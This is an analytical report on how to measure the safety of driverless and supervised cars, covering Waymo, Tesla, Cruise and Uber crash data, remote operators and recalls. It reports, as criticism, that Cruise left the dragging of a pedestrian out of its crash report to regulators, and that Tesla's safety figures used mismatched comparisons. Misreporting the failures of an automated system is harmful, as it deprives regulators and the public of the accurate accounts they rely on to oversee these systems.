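In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains nearly all of the gap. The two methods also include different vehicles and years, but the effects of those differences must be small or cancel out in these two cities. In San Francisco, a 3.6-fold gap remains after the correction.

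Geography is the most likely reason. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay, but Waymo then drove roughly within San Francisco itself. Waymo started with San Francisco County, which is much denser, and later gave more weight to the parts where its cars drive most. An older benchmark helps separate these steps. Waymo (2023) put San Francisco's human injury rate at 5.55 after correcting for unreported crashes but before applying the weighting.

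| Step from the institute's rate to Waymo's | Human injury rate | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Urban area, 2022 to 2024 | 1.27 | |
| Urban area, 2022 only | 1.39 | 1.1 |
| San Francisco County, passenger vehicles only | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Unreported crashes added | 5.55 | 1.5 |
| More weight for the streets Waymo uses, and later updates | 6.71 | 1.2 |

The period matters because the official mileage for the San Francisco area rose 29% in 2024, which lowered the calculated human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the state reports mileage. The definition of a vehicle can explain little of the difference, since passenger vehicles do more than 90% of urban driving. The last step combines several changes. For instance, Waymo merged its Bay Area service zones in 2026, so its current benchmark also covers places outside the city.

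The factor of 2.7 is the remainder that the other steps don't explain, so it could reflect errors as well as a real difference between the city and its suburbs. Californian crash records often lack coordinates, so the institute's researchers had to match place names to a map by hand, and any crashes they missed would make their human rate too low. Waymo's county figure could be too high if official estimates miss some of the driving on city streets. Calculating the institute's rate for San Francisco County alone could settle much of this uncertainty.

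Estimates of Waymo's injury crash rate also differ by source. Teoh and colleagues found five injury crashes in 16 million miles, or 0.31 per million miles. Waymo, which counts every reported injury, however slight, gives a rate of 0.67 per million miles over a longer period.

| Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco | Against 1.27 (IIHS) | Against 6.71 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (IIHS) | −76% | −95% |
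| 0.67 (Waymo) | −47% | −90% |

The fairest comparisons use both figures from the same team, which gives 76% and 90%. The other two mix a strict count with a loose one. Even in the combination least favourable to Waymo, its rate is about half the human rate.

The size of the gain is much less certain. Over Waymo's 82.4 million miles in the Bay Area, human drivers would have had about 550 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, but about 105 at the institute's. Waymo's cars had about 55, so they avoided about 500 injury crashes by the first benchmark or about 50 by the second.

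Waymo's weighting is the better choice for a city deciding whether to permit robotaxis downtown, since the cars replace driving on those streets. But a ban on human driving across the Bay Area would mostly affect people driving elsewhere, where crashes seem to be much rarer. The least favourable comparison also matters more for a ban, because if Waymo's injury rate were 53% of the average driver's, anyone with half the average rate would be about as safe as a Waymo.

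### Comparing crashes without mileage

Even without mileage, researchers can compare the kinds of crashes that automated cars and people have. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang assembled 2,450 crashes reported by all companies between 2021 and August 2026. The human data, a national sample of police-reported crashes, end in 2024, so the comparison could include only 828 of the automated crashes. Jang had a language model read each narrative and assign it one of the crash types that NHTSA uses for human drivers.

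Two differences held up under every severity cutoff Jang used. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for automated vehicles than for human drivers, at 23% to 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19% to 56%. These percentages cannot show whether a fleet is safer overall, because doubling its crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

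A method called quasi-induced exposure comes closer to measuring a crash rate. In most rear-end crashes, the driver in front did little to cause the collision. If such drivers are hit more or less at random, their cars are a fair sample of the traffic, and the number of times a fleet's cars are rear-ended can stand in for its mileage. Dividing the number of times the fleet's cars rear-end others by the number of times they are rear-ended measures how often the fleet causes these crashes. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1.

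Jang found that driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them, a ratio of 0.121 (interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval was wider, from 0 to 0.45. This is some of the little evidence that other companies' cars also avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

The method fails if a fleet's driving makes people run into it. Suppose human drivers hit others 10 times and are hit 10 times over some distance. An automated fleet that covers the same distance and brakes abruptly might hit others twice and be hit 16 times. It would have 18 crashes instead of 20, but its ratio of hitting others to being hit would be 0.125 instead of 1, which would look like a much larger improvement.

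Waymo's mileage makes it possible to test this for one company. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, driverless Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. The second result just misses statistical significance but gives no sign that Waymo's cars attract rear-end crashes. If anything, the ratio understates their advantage in avoiding the car ahead. Smoother braking might still reduce how often others hit them.

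Jang also found a weakness in the narratives, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified only seven of these crashes from the narratives alone. Jang therefore used the points of contact to calculate the ratio. Teoh and colleagues used the narratives to determine which vehicle struck the other, so their 91% may be somewhat too high, though human readers may be less easily misled by them.

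### Towed cars and empty cars

Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, because a private car usually needs one only if it is badly damaged. But a robotaxi company may tow a car for a displaced sensor or a software fault. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

The difference can create false findings. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, backing crashes looked 10.3 times as common among automated cars as among human drivers, and sideswipes between cars going the same way looked 2.2 times as common. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained, and the share of sideswipes fell to about a third of the share among human drivers.

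Empty cars skew the injury figures in Waymo's favour. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, but Jang found the automated car empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes serious enough for the comparison, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, someone was injured in 44% of the crashes and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

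Jang compared how severe crashes were, not how often they happened, so this does not mean that 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is false. The insurance institute's data allow a rough estimate of the effect on the rate. Of the 33 reportable crashes of occupied Waymos, 15 involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with six of the 31 crashes of empty ones. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had led to these outcomes at the same rate, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and Waymo's reduction on this measure would have been 66% instead of 75%.

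Occupied and empty cars may also drive at different times and on different roads, so neither Jang's adjustment nor this one is exact. Whether to adjust at all depends on the question. Teoh and colleagues point out that putting fewer people at risk could count as a real benefit, as long as empty cars do not add too much traffic. But the adjusted figure is more relevant to someone whom the law forces to give up driving, because that person will be inside the car.

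### Dawn, dusk and turning

One peer-reviewed study appears to show that automated cars are much more dangerous than human drivers in some conditions. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) reports that accidents involving automated cars are 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk as those of human drivers, and almost twice as likely during turns.

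In medicine, a case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who do not, to see which group was more often exposed to something harmful. Abdel-Aty and Ding used 548 accidents involving automated cars in California as the cases. For each, they chose as controls five accidents involving human-driven cars at a similar place, hour and day of the week. Because the study included only accidents, its odds ratios show how the two groups' accidents differ, but not how often either group has them.

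Suppose, for example, that over the same distance and in the same mix of light, human drivers have 100 crashes, five of them at dawn or dusk, and automated cars have 20, three of them at dawn or dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk are 3 to 17 for the automated cars and 5 to 95 for the human drivers, which gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The automated cars still had fewer crashes at dawn or dusk than the human drivers, but their advantage was smaller then than at other times.

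The dawn result is also fragile. Abdel-Aty and Ding report in their supplement that 2.55% of the 548 automated accidents, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of all the human accidents they collected. The ratio of 5.25 appears only after matching and adjusting for other factors. Because they matched accidents by time of day, most of the accidents in a group would have happened in the same light, so the estimate depends on the few groups in which the light differed. For turning, the unadjusted shares were almost equal, at 10.8% and 10.5%.

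The favourable results have the same limits. Abdel-Aty and Ding found an odds ratio of 0.335 for rain, which could mean that automated cars handle rain well or that companies kept them off wet roads. They found a ratio of 0.097 for deaths, but the human accidents came from police files and the automated ones from reports that included minor scrapes. Their data also include accidents in which a person was driving the automated car, including 72% of the 67 rear-end crashes in which an automated vehicle hit a conventional one.

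Jang's finding that automated cars have few crashes while turning across traffic seems to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's result for turning, but the two studies covered different cars and grouped turns differently. Abdel-Aty and Ding combined all turns and included cars with safety drivers, while Jang looked at driverless cars and separated turns across another car's path from other turns. Neither study shows how often automated cars crash per turn. A regulator could use Abdel-Aty and Ding's results to decide what to test first, for example by asking a company for its crash and mileage figures at dusk, but the results would not justify banning driverless cars at dusk.

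### One company's record

Teoh and colleagues coded crashes from every company but calculated rates only for Waymo, because no other company published the mileage they needed. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes with no driver in the car, 32 of them in San Francisco. Its crash rate there would have equalled that of the area's human drivers if it had driven 13 million driverless miles in the city, but would have been more than four times as high if it had driven 3 million. Nobody can tell from the federal reports which mileage is closer to the truth.

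California is a partial exception, because companies have had to report some of their mileage to the state. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used those figures to compare driverless Waymos and Cruises with supervised automated cars and Uber drivers in San Francisco. The paper also criticised the study of human ride-hailing that Cruise had used as a benchmark for its first million driverless miles. It argued that some of the study's choices made human drivers' crash rate look too high, such as using a citywide rate that was higher than the one the study had estimated with most confidence. Cruise published its comparison in 2023, the year California suspended its permits.

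Voluntary publication creates selection bias because companies whose cars rarely crash have more reason to publish their mileage than companies whose cars crash often. Published crash rates will therefore tend to come from the safer companies, even if every figure is correct. Inconsistent coding in the federal data can also bias a sample. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that 455 of the 456 crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's, so a researcher who selects only those crashes is studying almost only Waymo.

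A city that permits Waymo to operate can rely on Waymo's record, but a law requiring people to use "automated vehicles" would also cover companies whose crash rates outsiders don't know. Lawmakers could instead approve each company on its own record, but a mandate would then leave everyone dependent on the one or two companies that qualified.

### Repairing the federal data

The federal data have gaps partly because they were collected to monitor systems. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such data are not automatically suitable for comparing a system with something else. An evaluator must first show that the recorded events, exposure, operating conditions and comparison group all match the claim. The paper also describes a conflict between access to data and independence, because the company with the best data has an interest in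 the result.

Missing details make outside checks harder. Companies redact nearly all the narratives at least partly, and some completely. Where the narratives do describe the damage, "minor damage" sometimes seems to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windshield. The records do not distinguish a remote worker who steers a car from one who only advises it. They show whether automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but not always whether it was on at the moment of impact.

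NHTSA's higher reporting thresholds of June 2025 should reduce the number of reports researchers have to read, since 78% of the crashes in the institute's sample were too minor for a person to report. Because fewer crashes now qualify, a fall in reports after that date does not by itself mean that the cars became safer. The thresholds also do not fully match those for human drivers, since a light knock can destroy a sensor worth more than $1,000. The 2025 amendment also removed postcodes from the reporting form, though Waymo notes that NHTSA restored them that September.

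In a letter to NHTSA in April 2026, IIHS (2026) proposed about a dozen changes. The main ones were:

- Every company should report its mileage each month, by location.
- The database should have one up-to-date record for each crash.
- Companies should not be allowed to redact whole narratives, and should describe damage in standard terms.
- Each record should give the level of automation in use just before impact, and say whether a remote worker was driving or advising.
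- Injuries should follow the scale that police use.

Teoh and colleagues add that companies should report driverless and supervised miles separately. The institute's proposed test of success is whether a researcher can download the latest file, run a program and get usable results. It also argues that companies need not do more paperwork overall, because they would have far fewer crashes to report if the reporting thresholds matched those for human drivers. NHTSA could keep a shorter form for minor crashes that might reveal a defect.

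Language models could speed up the reading of crash reports, but they are not yet reliable enough to replace the coders. Using the institute's criteria for which crashes to include, Jang's model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the three researchers. When Jang added or removed details that should have made no difference, such as the operator's name or a mention that the automated car was towed, the model's answer changed about 18% of the time.

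The speed of independent analysis matters because a fleet can change a great deal before anyone outside the company has checked it. The institute published its study in July 2026, using crashes up to the end of 2024. By the time it was published, Waymo had driven more than five times the distance the study covered, in more cities and with newer software.

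## What driving data show about the human supervisor

Waymo and Teoh and colleagues calculated crash rates only for cars with no driver, and compared them with the rates for people driving ordinary cars. Their results support the claim that the machine crashes less often than a human driver. The case for removing a supervisor depends on a different claim, that the machine does no better with a human watching it. A government relies on this claim if it lets companies leave out the pedals or forbids passengers from taking over.

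Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and an automated car on its own has 1. If a supervisor would prevent half of the automated car's crashes, the supervised car would have 0.5, and removing the supervisor would double the crash rate. If supervisors tend to grab the wheel at the wrong moment, the supervised car might have 1.2, and removing them would reduce crashes. In both cases the car on its own has 75% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, so that figure doesn't help in deciding whether to keep the supervisor.

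### Adding automation to a human driver

Most supervised automation is in private cars with Level 2 systems. Studies of these cars usually compare drivers who have the system with drivers who don't. They therefore measure the effect of adding automation, and give only indirect evidence about the effect of having a person supervise it.

One of the most careful studies is Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It covers Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Cicchino got each car's options from its manufacturer, took crashes from police records in 17 states, and estimated mileage from odometer readings. The cars with partial automation also had simpler safety aids, such as automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, so they are best compared with cars that had only those aids. Cicchino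 counted rear-end and lane-departure crashes on freeways and similar roads, where the automation had the best chance of helping, and repeated the analysis for slow roads, where drivers would seldom use it.

| Crash type | Difference on freeways (95% interval) | Difference on roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car in front | −26% (−45% to 0%) | −43% (−59% to −20%) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | −25% (−44% to 0%) | −31% (−49% to −7%) |
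| BMW, leaving the lane | −11% (−32% to +17%) | Not significant |

Cars with Nissan's system had a quarter fewer of these crashes on freeways. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain much of that gap, because it is at least as large on slow roads, where the system's lane centering works only behind another car. Better headlights may be part of the explanation, since the difference in lane departures was larger in the dark. People who pay for the option may also drive more carefully.

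Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. But a benefit could have gone undetected, because Cicchino could not tell when drivers had the system switched on. In a trial of Volvo's system, drivers used it for only 8% to 20% of their freeway miles on average. A system that halved the crash rate while switched on, but was on for a fifth of the miles, would cut total crashes by about 10%, too little for this study to detect. The possible gain is also small, because in 2021 only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were of the relevant types and happened on interstate highways.

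### How well people watch

A supervisor is useful only if they notice problems in time. In the research that Cicchino reviews, people using partial automation did other tasks more often, and looked away from the road more often and for longer, than when they drove unaided.

Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's case for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, reports fewer signs of driver fatigue when the system is on. FSD is a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. On North American highways in 2025, Tesla's driver monitoring detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD on, compared with 1.34 in manual driving. However, drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla did not adjust for the time of day. A driver who is not tired may also still be distracted, for example by a phone. Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla almost felt comfortable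 letting people text while FSD drove, but six months later the company still required active supervision, according to Reuters (2026).

Supervisors prevent some crashes. Two former Tesla employees described clips to Reuters in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk. Such workers see only the clips their managers assign, so their accounts are evidence that rescues happen, but not of how often they happen.

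Federal crash reports include cases in which a safety driver took over and the car still crashed. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,437 crashes of light vehicles with automated driving systems by who was in control. In 2021, 28% of the crashes came after a safety driver had deliberately switched the automation off, but in 2025 only 3% did. The share fell because by 2025 most of the cars that crashed had no safety driver. Among crashes with a safety driver on board, the share was roughly 30% in both years and lower in between. A count limited to crashes with the automation still on at impact would leave out all the crashes that followed a takeover.

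Crashes after a deliberate takeover also differ from crashes with no safety driver. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 8 of 24 cases after a takeover, compared with 8 of 242 with no safety driver. Safety drivers may have taken over because the car was already about to hit something, or some of them may have steered into the other vehicle. Takeovers that prevent a crash don't produce a crash report, so these counts cannot show whether supervisors prevent more crashes than they cause.

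### Tesla's miles per collision

Tesla has published the most widely quoted figures on supervised automation. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, its older and simpler system, and one per 993,000 miles without it (Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*). In February 2026, it reported 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles with FSD, or one per 5.3 million miles (Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*).

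Tesla executives have said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found that Tesla reached this figure by counting its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but comparing them with national figures for all crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters with only airbag crashes on both sides, the ratio fell to about three. Benedetti does not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because the comparison has other faults.

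The age of the cars affects comparisons of crash rates. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and American vehicles as a whole 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better crash protection and driver aids. Road type matters too. Cicchino notes that when Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for the amount of freeway driving, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the comparison and claimed seven times fewer major collisions for FSD. Koopman objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the way to tell whether FSD helps is to compare it with modern Teslas driven with FSD off. On Tesla's highway figures, the cars travel 8.9 million miles per collision with FSD on and 5 million with it off, a ratio of 1.8.

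Tesla's European submission breaks down its North American figures by road type, which makes it possible to correct for vehicle age and road mix together. From January to October 2025, cars using FSD had 382 major collisions (those that set off an airbag or similar restraint) over 1.91 billion miles, or 0.20 per million miles.

| Manual driving used for comparison | Major collisions per million miles | FSD's rate compared with it |
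|---|---|---|
| Older Teslas without active safety features | 1.18 | 83% lower |
| Teslas with active safety features | 0.51 | 61% lower |
| The same newer cars, on FSD's mix of roads | 0.39 | 49% lower |

The last step matters because 63% of FSD's miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles that people drove themselves, and manual driving in the newer cars had about 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it. The road mix also changes over time. Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, notes in the newsletter post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the non-highway share of FSD's miles rose from 36% in one Tesla report to 42% in another eleven months later. At Tesla's 2025 rates, that shift would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7% even if the software drove as well as before.

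The remaining 49% is not a measure of the software. Tesla describes its results as observational associations, not causal estimates, because it could not adjust for weather, traffic, darkness or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers tend to switch such systems off when the road gets difficult, so those harder miles count as manual driving.

More importantly, every FSD mile had a driver who could take over. At the manual rate on the same roads, FSD would have had about 750 major collisions instead of 382. If drivers prevented the other 370 or so by taking over, FSD alone would be no safer than manual driving. That would require only one rescue every 5.2 million miles. Koopman estimates that the average equipped car has driven about 2,200 miles on FSD, so this is one rescue among some 2,300 cars over all their FSD driving. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often drivers prevent major collisions,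 but it is probably more often than that. A car with FSD and a driver may well be safer than a driver alone, but these figures are not evidence that the driver is unnecessary.

Some failed takeovers are also missing from FSD's crash record. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within the last five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers the car into danger and the driver takes over but crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent NHTSA a letter asking whether it had examined Tesla's use of the five-second window. The office also repeated Koopman's warning that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Missing those crashes makes Tesla look better against national figures. It matters less when comparing FSD with manual driving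 in a Tesla, since crashes of both kinds can go unreported.

Tesla also cites 793,000 miles of testing by its engineers in Europe, with no collision that it blames on FSD. Even at the North American rate for manual driving, cars would average only about 0.3 major collisions over that distance.

### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas looks like a natural experiment. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, usually in the front passenger seat, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. Motorhead counted 43 crashes in the federal reports up to September 2026, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. Two of the crashes with a monitor injured someone, and one of the crashes without a monitor put someone in hospital.

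Rates are harder to obtain because Tesla does not have to publish its mileage for each kind of operation. Fortune (2026) gives an estimate for the first seven months, and Motorhead gives one for the driverless cars.

| Operation | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | About 800,000 | 17.5 (9.6 to 29) |
| Driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 12 (7.7 to 18) |

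On these numbers, the cars crashed less often without a monitor, though the difference could easily be chance. The estimate for the monitored cars is also based on paid miles, which exclude miles driven empty. If they drove one empty mile for every paid one, as Waymo's cars in California roughly do, their crash rate would be 8.8, lower than the driverless cars' rate. The table also omits five of the 19 monitored crashes because no published mileage covers the later monitored driving. Without the full mileage, nobody can tell whether removing the monitors raised or lowered the crash rate.

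The same gap allows opposite accounts of Tesla's driverless cars. In July 2026 Tesla told investors that the cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The cars had been in six reported crashes in May and June alone, though some were plainly not the car's fault. In both crashes from mid-June to mid-July, a person drove into a stationary Tesla, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026).

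Motorhead argues that crashes then grew faster than mileage, since there were 15 in August and September. But if Tesla's July figure and the later total of nearly 2 million miles count the same thing, the cars had at least 6 crashes in their first 380,000 miles and at most 18 in the next 1.6 million. The rate would then have fallen from about 16 crashes per million miles to about 11, though there were too few crashes to be confident in either trend.

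In the autumn of 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months, again without the mileage needed to interpret them.

In five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, a person was driving the car remotely. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one from July 2025, in which the monitor on board asked for help and a remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence. Motorhead found that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Tesla reported the automation as engaged in all five, so an analyst who relied on that classification would blame the software for crashes that happened under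 human control.

Even complete mileage data would not make it fair to compare supervised cars with driverless ones. Companies put supervisors in cars that run early software or drive unfamiliar routes, and remove them once the cars do well. Suppose a supervisor halves the risk of a crash, but the company uses supervisors only where the risk is three times as high. The supervised cars will then have 50% more crashes per mile than the driverless ones, and the supervisor will appear to cause crashes. If a company instead keeps its supervisors on quiet test routes and sends the driverless cars downtown, supervisors can look more effective than they are.

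### The people behind driverless cars

People still help driverless cars. Waymo's remote staff respond when a car sends a question, and the car can reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. They do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, the robotaxi company Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by early 2025, according to Human Progress.

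Human Progress overstates the evidence when it takes Waymo's ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week. That is about 1 minute and 45 seconds of staff time per ride, enough for a short question on nearly every trip. The staff may be idle most of the time, but only the number of requests would show whether they are.

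No company will disclose that number. For Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the senator's staff asked seven companies how often remote workers intervene, and all seven refused to answer. They did describe what the workers may do:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; some US staff can move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad |
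| Tesla | Advise, or drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise only | Not given |

Waymo says its staff have never moved a car that way outside training (Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*). Aurora says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its trucks act on a suggestion only when they can do so safely.

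The delay matters little when a car has stopped for remote advice. But a car moving at 25 mph travels about nine feet in 250 milliseconds, so advice about moving traffic can be out of date when it arrives. The advice can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, although the companies had assured the senator that their cars would not follow dangerous guidance.

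Waymo's crash rate therefore covers the cars and remote staff together, and nobody has published a rate for the cars alone. Several companies say their cars will pull over or stop if they lose contact. Without remote staff, Waymo's cars might cause few additional crashes but spend much longer stopped in traffic, where other drivers could hit them and they could block ambulances. Seventy remote staff can also help only about 2% of the fleet at once, so if a fault left many cars needing help at the same time, most of them would quickly be left waiting.

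Remote staff cannot replace an in-car supervisor either. They deal with situations the car identifies as difficult, while a person in the driver's seat may catch a mistake the car has not detected. Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence that its cars rarely make such mistakes with serious results, but a supervisor might still prevent some of the remaining crashes.

### A trial of the supervisor's effect

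A company could isolate the effect of a human supervisor by randomly assigning trips to cars with or without a supervisor, using the same software, streets and hours. If it ran the trial in a city where its cars already operate without drivers, it would add supervisors to some trips without removing them from any. Researchers would count each crash under the group its trip was assigned to, regardless of who had control at impact. The difference between the two groups' crash rates would then include the effects of successful rescues, failed takeovers and crashes that supervisors cause.

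The size of the trial depends on the effect that the researchers want to detect. For two groups with crash rates λ₁ and λ₂, each must drive about

n ≈ 7.85 × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

miles for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 95% level. Waymo's cars are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If supervisors would halve that rate, each group would need about 70 million miles, and Waymo's whole fleet could complete the trial in roughly eight months. At 25 mph, the supervisors would have to sit through 2.8 million hours of driving.

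Showing that supervisors make no important difference is harder, because a small trial that finds no effect may have missed one. If removing supervisors actually has no effect, the groups with and without them would each need to drive about 586 million miles to establish that removal raises the injury-crash rate by no more than 20%. The present fleet would need more than five years to drive the miles for both groups. Researchers could finish sooner by counting minor contacts, which are about eight times as common, but supervisors who prevent those may not prevent fatal crashes.

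A cheaper method is to record every takeover and simulate what the car would have done if the person had not intervened. This identifies the takeovers that prevented a crash, but it relies on the simulator to predict how other road users would have reacted. For remote staff, a company could randomly delay some answers by half a minute when the car is stopped somewhere safe, and record how often the car solves the problem by itself.

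The supervisors in such a trial would have to work ordinary shifts, since someone who supervises for an hour under observation will probably pay more attention than someone in the sixth month of the job. The result would also apply only to the kind of supervisor tested, so a trial with trained employees would not show how much protection a car owner provides after a year in which the automation has almost never made a mistake.

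## Crash investigations and recalls: what an average rate leaves out

A trial of supervisors would produce another average, whereas crash investigators try to find out how a single event happened. They can find a software fault or a situation the company never tested, but they cannot learn from one event how often such events happen. The events they study are also a skewed sample, because bystanders film a driverless car's mistakes far more readily than a human driver's.

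### What one crash can reveal

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal body that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. According to its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, it examined the software, Uber's safety culture and oversight of the safety driver, and state and federal testing policy.

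The board's final report, from 2019, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid false alarms, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

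Uber's test cars had driven perhaps 3 million miles by then. A fleet with the average American death rate would have about a 3% chance of a death within that distance. The death was therefore suspicious but not conclusive, especially as several other companies were testing and any of them could have had the first death. Even without statistics, an engineer who learned of the design faults before the crash would have had good reason to stop the tests.

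The 2023 Cruise crash exposed a different kind of gap. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a minor collision to avoid blocking traffic. When one of them hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. A human driver who had just run someone over would almost certainly have stayed put.

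In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in San Francisco have a serious-injury crash about every 2.6 million miles, by Waymo's benchmark. By Cruise's estimate, the fault would therefore have raised the fleet's serious-injury crash rate by at most about a quarter of the human rate, and perhaps by only 3% of it. A fleet with this fault could still have been safer than human drivers on average, but it would have kept dragging people until somebody investigated.

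Cruise made its crash harder to investigate by omitting from its report to NHTSA that the car had dragged a pedestrian. It later admitted in a criminal settlement that the report was false. Crash investigations depend on the company's honesty even more than crash rates do, because one omission can hide how the system failed.

Investigators can also disagree with a company about what a crash is evidence of. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's opening summary, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB had video, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which she got out of a car in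 a queue and crossed quickly in front of it. The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone.

Waymo said that its car braked to under 6 mph before it touched the child, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That is a good answer to how well the car reacted, but the comparison starts when the child appears, so it cannot settle whether the car had been careful enough before that. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going more slowly, with children and double-parked cars all around. The school's 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. If the car braked at a constant rate from 17 mph to 6 mph, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it from any speed below about 16 mph, so at 15 mph it would probably not have touched her. This calculation is rough, and many human drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph.

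### One release in three thousand cars

Every car in a robotaxi fleet normally runs the same software, so a single fault can cause the same mistake in all of them, whereas a careless human driver endangers the people near one car.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes how this happened with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove past the stop arm.

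Waymo had installed the release across most of its fleet by mid-September and estimated that all 3,067 cars had the defect. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault added nothing to its crash rate, even though children were getting on and off the buses. No statistical test could have justified acting on a single case, but NHTSA opened its inquiry in October based on one media report about one car in Atlanta, according to the agency's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

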